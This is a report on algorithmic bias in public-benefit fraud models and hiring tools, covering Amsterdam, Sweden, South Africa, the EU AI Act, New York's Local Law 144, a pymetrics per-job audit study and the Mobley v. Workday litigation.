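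In the summer of 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

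Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the 3,400 past investigations in the training data had found something worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have fixed the reversal.

Chance may partly explain the gap between men and women in the pilot. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22% more often. A model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. A longer pilot could have settled the question, but it would have meant investigating more people who had done nothing wrong.

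Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that by ending the pilot, the city also chose to go back to caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased too. The consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has repeatedly postponed it.

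Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks more testing would not have helped. In his view, Amsterdam used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend, but the idea was fundamentally bad because a government should not judge people by predictions from past data. He had also warned that balancing the data by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the caseworkers discriminate, but does not see this as a reason to automate their work. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

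In the pilot, bias tests on old applications did not predict how the model would treat new ones, even though the city had full access to the model, the data and outside advice. This does not show that every such model would fail, or that the caseworkers are fairer.

### Sweden's refusal and the fear of gaming

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, by contrast, resisted disclosing information about the models it used to flag benefit claims. Lighthouse Reports asked about them in October 2021. Over the next three years the agency rejected nearly all of the reporters' dozens of requests, and they went to court twice. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts that when they eventually asked for figures already printed in the agency's annual reports, the agency called those confidential too. Its main argument was that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection.

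The reporters instead got data from a separate body that supervises the agency. That body had criticised one of the models in 2018, and it released the data behind its report. The data covered 6,129 investigations in 2017 of parents who had claimed a benefit for looking after sick children. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The reporters therefore had outcomes and an identifiable random sample but no model or list of inputs, which was almost the reverse of what they had from Rotterdam.

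The random sample made it possible to measure the model's errors. Women in the sample made no more mistakes on their claims than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often, according to Lighthouse Reports. A woman whose claim was correct was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a man whose claim was correct. For people with a foreign background, the ratio was 2.4. The agency replied that wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. But payments can stop during an investigation, and some parents were left without money for basic needs.

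The agency's fear of gaming has some basis. If a model flags any claim for more than three days, a dishonest parent who learns this can split a five-day claim in two, and the agency loses a useful signal. The objection is strongest for exact thresholds and for inputs that people can easily change without changing their behaviour, and much weaker for age or sex. It hardly applies to error rates, since a cheat who knows that the model wrongly flags more women still has nothing to change. The agency never explained how such figures would help anyone evade the model. It can also keep investigating some claims at random, which nobody can avoid by learning how the model works.

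The agency's secrecy also made its questionable figures hard to scrutinize. It justified its checks partly by estimating that parents defrauded it of 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year. For this estimate, staff checked a random sample of claims and counted every claim with two or more incorrect days as fraud, without investigating intent. Nearly a quarter of faulty claims were fraudulent by that definition, but the share falls to just over 6% with a cut-off of four days. The agency refused to justify the two-day cut-off, again saying that this would help fraudsters, although it used the cut-off to estimate fraud, not to choose whom to investigate.

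Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. The agency withdrew the model during the inspection, and the authority closed the case that November because the model was no longer in use, Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports. The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law. It has no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences, which the agency expects to be fairly accurate.

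### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

An automated check can be hard to challenge even when it uses no trained model and the government publishes the rule. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month to around 8 million working-age adults with little or no income.

People apply to the South African Social Security Agency online, declare their means and answer questions about where their money comes from. The agency can then search databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, for signs of income or other support. It can also check with banks how much money the applicant received that month. Anyone who received more than R624 does not qualify. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank's figure prevailed if it conflicted with the databases. Applicants cannot see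 the government records the agency checks them against.

Bank records are easy to misread. If an unemployed woman receives R700 from a neighbour to buy groceries for both households, the deposit puts her over the limit, although most of the money isn't hers. If someone sends R650 to an unemployed brother, who passes it on to his unemployed wife, the same money can disqualify both husband and wife.

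The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. The judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) records that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the government tightened the criteria. The new rules also lowered the income limit, so the automated checks may explain only part of the drop.

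The two groups cited a 2021 estimate by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. The unit inferred this partly from the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years out of date in a country where people change jobs often. The estimate predates the 2022 rules, so it does not measure the later system.

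At the appeal hearing, the groups gave an error rate of 33% and said that 99% of applicants' appeals failed, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). The failure rate does not show whether the original decisions were right, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. An applicant rejected because of an outdated record therefore had little chance of correcting it.

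The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for such a large scheme. It argued that without the check, the state would pay people who did not need help. It also said that ignoring loans and gifts could raise the cost by as much as R60 billion a year. The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, and argued that a broader one would correct wrongful rejections.

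The High Court ruled against the government in January 2025. Judge Twala accepted that a public scheme needs safeguards against fraud, but held that the state may not use them to exclude eligible people and save money. He defined income as money a person regularly receives from work or investments, and financial support as regular help to which the person has a right. One-off deposits count as neither. The court found that the regulations were meant to assess a person's means, while the bank check measured money arriving in an account.

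The court also struck down the rules that authorised the automated bank and database checks, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The law firm Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) adds that the court criticised outdated databases and required the government to accept new evidence on appeal. The court also required the agency to accept applications in person.

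The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges questioned whether an online system excluded people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The judges had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before completing a permanent replacement.

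### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, makes much of the three checks a legal duty. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 10 sets requirements for the data a provider uses to train, validate and test such a system. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, so a city that builds its own model can be one.

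The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the authority will use the system. Providers must examine their design choices and state their assumptions about what the data measure. They must also know the data's source and original purpose, manage how staff label and clean the data, and look for gaps and likely sources of bias.

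Rotterdam would have had trouble meeting the data requirements in Article 10 of the EU AI Act, because its data included 52 young people and a language code that nobody could explain. But the Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" without setting a number, so regulators and courts will have to decide how many people are enough. A provider can also disclose that its fraud label includes honest mistakes, but the label is still a poor target for a model to predict. Most of Article 10 wouldn't apply to South Africa's matching rule even if the Act covered that country, because nobody trained the rule on data. A fixed rule written entirely by people may not count as an AI system under the Act.

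The Act requires providers to describe their data and methods in technical documentation, but it does not make this public. The regulators who enforce the Act can see the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, and can obtain the source code under stricter conditions. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request the documentation when their work requires it. Both must protect confidential information. An authority that buys a system gets instructions covering its accuracy and limits, and the public gets a short entry in an EU database. The Act gives reporters no right to the full documentation, so they would still have to rely on freedom-of-information laws, as they did in Rotterdam.

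These duties were due to apply to welfare systems from August 2026. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) notes that amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems they already had in use.

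## Hiring tests that pass an audit in total and fail job by job

European welfare agencies mostly disclosed how their models treated people only when reporters or courts pressed them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly audit comparing how often it selects applicants of each sex and race. But researchers have found few of these audits, and the rules let auditors combine applicants for many different jobs. Records from the vendor pymetrics show how much combining jobs can hide.

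### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, with its rules and official guidance, covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify applicants for jobs or promotions. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it.

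An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission the audit and supply the data, but the legal duty falls on the employer. (The lawsuit Mobley v. Workday concerns a vendor's liability.)

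If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above that median. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

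Two groups can have equal scoring rates even when their selection rates differ widely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

Employers must post the audit's date, the source of its data, and each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which characteristics it will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

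### What an audit can leave out

The law does not require an employer to act on the results. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The auditor also does not have to check whether people with high scores do the job better, so an audit can comply even if nobody examines whether the vendor chose a sensible target variable. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

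The City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* illustrates the sampling rules with an example. A vendor gives an auditor records from several employers, covering 2,571 applicants. The impact ratio is 0.979 for women and 0.84 for black applicants. The auditor leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, and reports only how many there were.

The lowest impact ratio in the example, 0.789, is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. These women make up less than 2% of the data, and auditors may omit the ratio for any group that small if they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. Omitting the ratio keeps readers from drawing too much from a tiny sample, but small minorities may never get a usable result.

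The example also treats everyone who applied to any of the employers as one pool. Under the city's guidance, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records to a shared audit, but an employer new to it can rely entirely on others' records. The published ratio may therefore cover jobs that have little in common with the one an applicant wants.

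### Few published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the findings and writing to employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

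About 5% of the employers had therefore posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown. An employer without a posted audit may not use a hiring algorithm, or may have decided that its algorithm falls outside the law. It may also have kept an audit private or posted it where the students couldn't find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two companies can use the same model and have different duties because one gives the score less weight. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Galdón-Clavell later cited the 5% as a share of "covered employers", but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered.

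Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But employers decide whether to publish, so the public results have a problem similar to selective labels. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

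The law gives employers a reason to withhold poor audit results. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines could total at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The law may still have changed some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

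### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Both write for DCI, a consultancy that sells help with the audits of hiring tools that the law requires, and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

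DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP took the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, so its review could not have found a company that had published no audit.

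DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Its failure to see widespread violations is therefore weak evidence that employers comply. People can report a missing audit, summary or notice on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that software screened them.

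The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### How pymetrics screened applicants

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily more informative ones. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined individual records that the city's published summaries do not include. Pymetrics gave them data on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

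Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 people who already did the job and trained a model to distinguish them from random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

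The target was therefore resemblance to current employees, which may differ from being good at the job. The researchers had no data on how well anyone later performed, so they could not check whether the target was appropriate. They also didn't know whom the employers hired. They treated the 42% of applications that pymetrics did not recommend as rejections because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read.

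The games did not use names or ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before clients used it. In a 2021 study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had built a constraint on adverse impact into their training.

### How a pooled ratio hides a failing job

In an analysis published in 2023, researchers at pymetrics combined all applications across jobs and employers and found no differences in selection rates that would prompt scrutiny under US discrimination law. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled their own data. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

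But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. Suppose one vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Job B | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 0.91 |

Job A fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. But job B attracts three times as many people and treats black and white applicants alike, so the pooled ratio passes. If job A had selected both groups at the same rate, 20 more black applicants would have gone forward, and equal treatment at job B doesn't help them.

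Opposite gaps in different jobs can also cancel out in the total. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet has similar overall selection rates for both sexes.

Pooling can create a gap as well. Suppose a test selects 10% of applicants for job C and 60% of applicants for job D, regardless of race. If 300 black applicants apply for C and 100 for D, 90 of the 400 succeed. If 100 white applicants apply for C and 300 for D, 190 of the 400 succeed. The pooled ratio of black to white selection rates is 0.47, although the rates are equal within each job. A vendor accused of bias on pooled figures alone would have good reason to ask for an analysis by job.

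### Testing each position separately

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant. To test significance, they calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group under test, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If a tool treats the groups alike, chance will produce a gap of 1.96 or more, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time. Job A has a z of 2.9, so it meets both conditions.

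The researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race, so the percentages below are shares of the positions tested, not of all 1,746.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
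| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction deals with the false alarms that come from running many tests. If each of 772 fair positions had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 39 would produce one. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups were treated alike. The limit is 0.05/m for the smallest of m p-values, 2 × 0.05/m for the next, and so on. The method finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then counts that result and every one ranked before it as significant.

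For example, suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20. Four are below the usual limit of 0.05. The method instead compares them, in order, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first three still count as significant. On average, no more than 5% of the results that the method accepts should be false alarms.

The corrected figure of 10.6% is the better estimate of how common the problem was across the vendor's clients. But the uncorrected results may matter as much in law, because a regulator investigating an employer over one job would not need to correct for all 772 tests.

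The 82 positions were among the busier ones, partly because a gap is easier to detect where more people apply. They received 26% of all applications from black applicants, and 31% of black applicants had applied to at least one of them. If black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. Under 2% of positions had adverse impact against women as a whole, but about half of the black women in the data had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against black women.

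Grouping similar jobs did not solve the problem either. Among computer and mathematical jobs, 15 of 48 positions showed adverse impact against black applicants before correction, but the ratio for the whole category was 0.81. An auditor who reported one figure per occupation would have passed the category.

The best argument for pooling is that many jobs attract too few applicants to test separately. An employer can learn almost nothing from an impact ratio based on 20 applications. But an auditor can pool only the jobs with few applicants and report results for each of the others. The New York rules already permit this because they set minimum requirements. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require analysis by position.

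These results do not establish that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but the employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need and that no alternative would meet that need with less discrimination. The researchers applied a US standard to applicants worldwide. London was the most common city in the data, and more than half of the applicants had no country recorded. A 2025 executive order has also put the legal theory behind adverse impact under review in the United States.

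### Applicants with no recorded race

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Some had not answered the question, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask it. The researchers did not guess the missing values.

Missing answers make a real gap harder to detect even if the people who answer are typical. Suppose only 40 of the 100 black and 40 of the 100 white applicants for job A report their race, and the selection rates among them are still 30% and 50%. The impact ratio remains 0.60, but z falls from 2.9 to 1.8, so the position no longer counts as showing adverse impact. A position where fewer than 30 people answer drops out of the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their results to understate the total adverse impact.

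That is a reasonable conclusion about the number of people and positions affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction. If high-scoring black applicants were more willing than low-scoring ones to report their race, the recorded selection rate for black applicants would be too high and the gap would look too small; if they were less willing, the gap would look too large. Applicants were asked their race on a screen at the end of the games, presumably before they knew the result, so rejection itself is less likely to have put them off answering. Employers could also have skewed the sample. If those most worried about their results refused to collect data on race, the positions tested would look better than the rest.

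### The terms of access

Pymetrics could not veto findings under its agreement with the researchers, which they printed in their paper. The company had 30 days to read a draft and could demand the removal of confidential information, but not of an embarrassing result. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper record its efforts.

Pymetrics could still have halted the work before the researchers had any results to publish. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the university would have had to stop using the data. The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it within 24 hours of the end of the term, which was 31 December 2025. Nobody outside pymetrics can now check this study the way Barenstein checked ProPublica's published data on COMPAS, finding a serious mistake three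 years after its release.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, or from asking applicants about race at all. A vendor that has no data on applicants' race can't calculate impact ratios by race, so it can't report a bad one.

### Rejection by every employer

Because the data covered many employers, the researchers could also study how often people were rejected from every position they applied to, which an audit of one company would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The figure would be about 3% if every decision were independent and had the average 42% chance of rejection. The researchers' baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, was also lower than the observed figure. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance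 also counted against them in later applications. In addition, 42 models were used by more than one company, so a person who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score twice.

The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But in a simulation where people applied to a more realistic range of jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to less than 0.1%. If the models had decided independently, ten would have been enough.

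The researchers compared these results with an experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment looked independent of one another. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate may deserve rejection from several jobs. Without data on performance, the researchers could not tell how much of the pattern came from deserved rejections.

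### Barcelona's job-matching service

An audit in Barcelona found a similar contrast between overall and detailed results when comparing men and women. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers. Its analysts turn each vacancy into search terms and filters, run the search on the commercial platform TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

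Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. But a breakdown of the shortlisting decisions by salary and working hours showed that women did worse in the better-paid and full-time jobs.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
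| Under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York-style audit would have found this system fair, but the argument compares two different stages, since the parity is in hiring and the gaps are in shortlisting. Local Law 144 requires an audit of the stage where the employer uses the tool, which here would be the search or the shortlist. It would not require separate results by salary or working hours, however, so a pooled shortlisting rate could still hide the gaps.

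The figures for some of the smaller groups need more caution. Analysts shortlisted only 3.5% of non-binary candidates, but that is ten shortlistings from just 285 records. None were forwarded to an employer, though at the rate for Spanish candidates, about one in 200, only one or two would have been. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but are missing from the data entirely. They might not have registered, the searches might have excluded them, or somebody might have removed their records when preparing the data.

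The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. Sex was missing from 24% of the records. Because each record is a pairing, one person can appear many times, which makes ordinary significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

The most serious gap in the records is at the search stage. TalentClue returns the profiles that match a search, but nobody records whom it left out. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible for a job, and the platform returns 100 of the women and 200 of the men. If the analyst shortlists 10% of each group returned, the impact ratio at the shortlisting stage is 1.00, and an auditor without the search records would see only that figure. But the shortlist contains 10 of the 1,000 eligible women and 20 of the 1,000 eligible men, so the ratio for the whole process is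 0.50.

The vendor, TalentClue, did not disclose its matching and ranking methods to the agency or the audit team. The agency did not record its analysts' search terms, even though the platform lets them filter candidates by sex and age. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not determine how much of the gap came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. Forcing TalentClue to reveal its ranking method would answer only part of that question, because the analysts' searches are lost.

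The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would alone have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so other changes must explain the rest of the drop. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies need continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits, because an audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the whole period.

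She has a commercial interest in that recommendation, because she founded and runs Eticas.ai, which sells algorithm audits, and the paper suggests that outside evaluation firms could support the monitoring. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the software her company built to help employers comply with Local Law 144. An EU research programme funded the Barcelona audit, and its main figures are simple rates that Barcelona Activa could recalculate from its own records.

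## Mobley v. Workday: who holds the evidence

Researchers could test pymetrics job by job because the company agreed to share its records. Job seekers suing Workday, a US maker of human-resources software, need similar records and have to get them through the courts. Their case began in 2023, and the two sides have spent much of it disputing who has the evidence and who must hand it over.

### The claim and the tools

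Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarises his allegations. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and he was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

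A rejection at that hour suggests that a computer made the decision, but it doesn't show whose rule the computer applied. The applicant would get the same email whether the employer had told the system to reject anyone who lacks a particular licence or an AI feature had given the CV a low score.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday's tools had a discriminatory effect and that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Workday could be an agent because its software allegedly took part in deciding whom to reject. By contrast, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignores the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent.

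Lin applied the same distinction in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which let other people join Mobley's age claim. The order covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. It excludes people screened only on criteria the employer chose. Workday said that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its platform in the period, but that figure does not show how many of them its AI had scored.

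One disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also compares applications with a job's requirements, and Fetch suggests earlier applicants to recruiters. Spotlight and Fetch both came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Mobley also challenged Workday Assessment Connector, which he alleged used pymetrics and learned from an employer's existing staff. Workday said the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. It also said that customers can turn its AI features on or off, and that Workday does not recommend applicants or screen them out.

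The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity and prove that the tools caused it. The evidence is divided among several parties.

| Evidence | Who has it | Check it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers turned on each feature | Workday | Sampling bias |
| Who applied, and their age, race and sex where recorded | Each employer, in an account on Workday's servers | Sampling bias, dataset robustness |
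| Each applicant's rating | The same accounts; Workday can look up Skills Match ratings if the employer consents | Sampling bias (whom the AI scored) |
| How a feature rates a match | The feature's developer | Analytic appropriateness |
| The employer's own criteria, and what recruiters did with the rating | Each employer | Analytic appropriateness |

Even with all this evidence, the result could depend on which ratings count as a recommendation, which Lin left the parties to agree on. Suppose that of 1,000 older applicants, 150 are rated strong and 350 good, compared with 250 and 300 of 1,000 younger applicants. If only "strong" counts, the impact ratio for older applicants is 15% / 25%, or 0.60. If "good" counts too, it is 50% / 55%, or 0.91.

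Workday also objected that its features might affect applicants differently at each employer. Lin answered that such differences do not defeat a claim if statistics show a net disparity from a single policy. The plaintiffs can therefore start with pooled figures, despite the problems with pooling described in the previous section.

### Early requests and lost time

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Mobley's first requests for evidence went to Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case at the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Mobley had asked for the data on group membership that Workday used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and Beeler accepted this. Workday also claimed legal privilege over its internal audits. A tester without group data could estimate each person's group, for example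 from names, but the order does not explain how Workday had tested for bias.

Mobley also wanted records of who had applied to several companies and how far those applicants got. Workday said it did not own those records. It suggested in its filings that the plaintiffs could subpoena the employers, according to *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025), a note by the law firm Seyfarth on press coverage of the dispute. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and it can reach companies outside the lawsuit.

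The plaintiffs were slow to try this. Workday gave them a customer list on 7 October 2025, but they had still issued no subpoenas by mid-January, two days before their request for a class action was due. Lin added in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that their lawyers had never filed the further arguments Beeler requested and appeared not to have downloaded some of the documents Workday had produced months earlier. Workday shared some responsibility for the delay because it was still producing documents. Even so, secrecy was not the only reason the plaintiffs lacked evidence.

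### The order of 29 May 2026

Beeler ruled on the main requests in May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, a law firm's summary of her order by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a victory for Workday on the two most important requests.

Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, covered the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests. The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects communications but not the facts behind them, a principle from the 1981 Supreme Court case *Upjohn*. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that Beeler considered the tests relevant but different from the facts in *Upjohn*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company, so disclosure might reveal their thinking. Workday had also given access only to people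 who needed the tests for legal advice.

The privilege covers only a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyse it, not the raw data. Beeler relied on an earlier case for this distinction, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers. But a reviewer needs to know those choices to check whether the analysis was appropriate. The ruling prevents the plaintiffs from learning what Workday found and whether it pooled all jobs or tested each separately.

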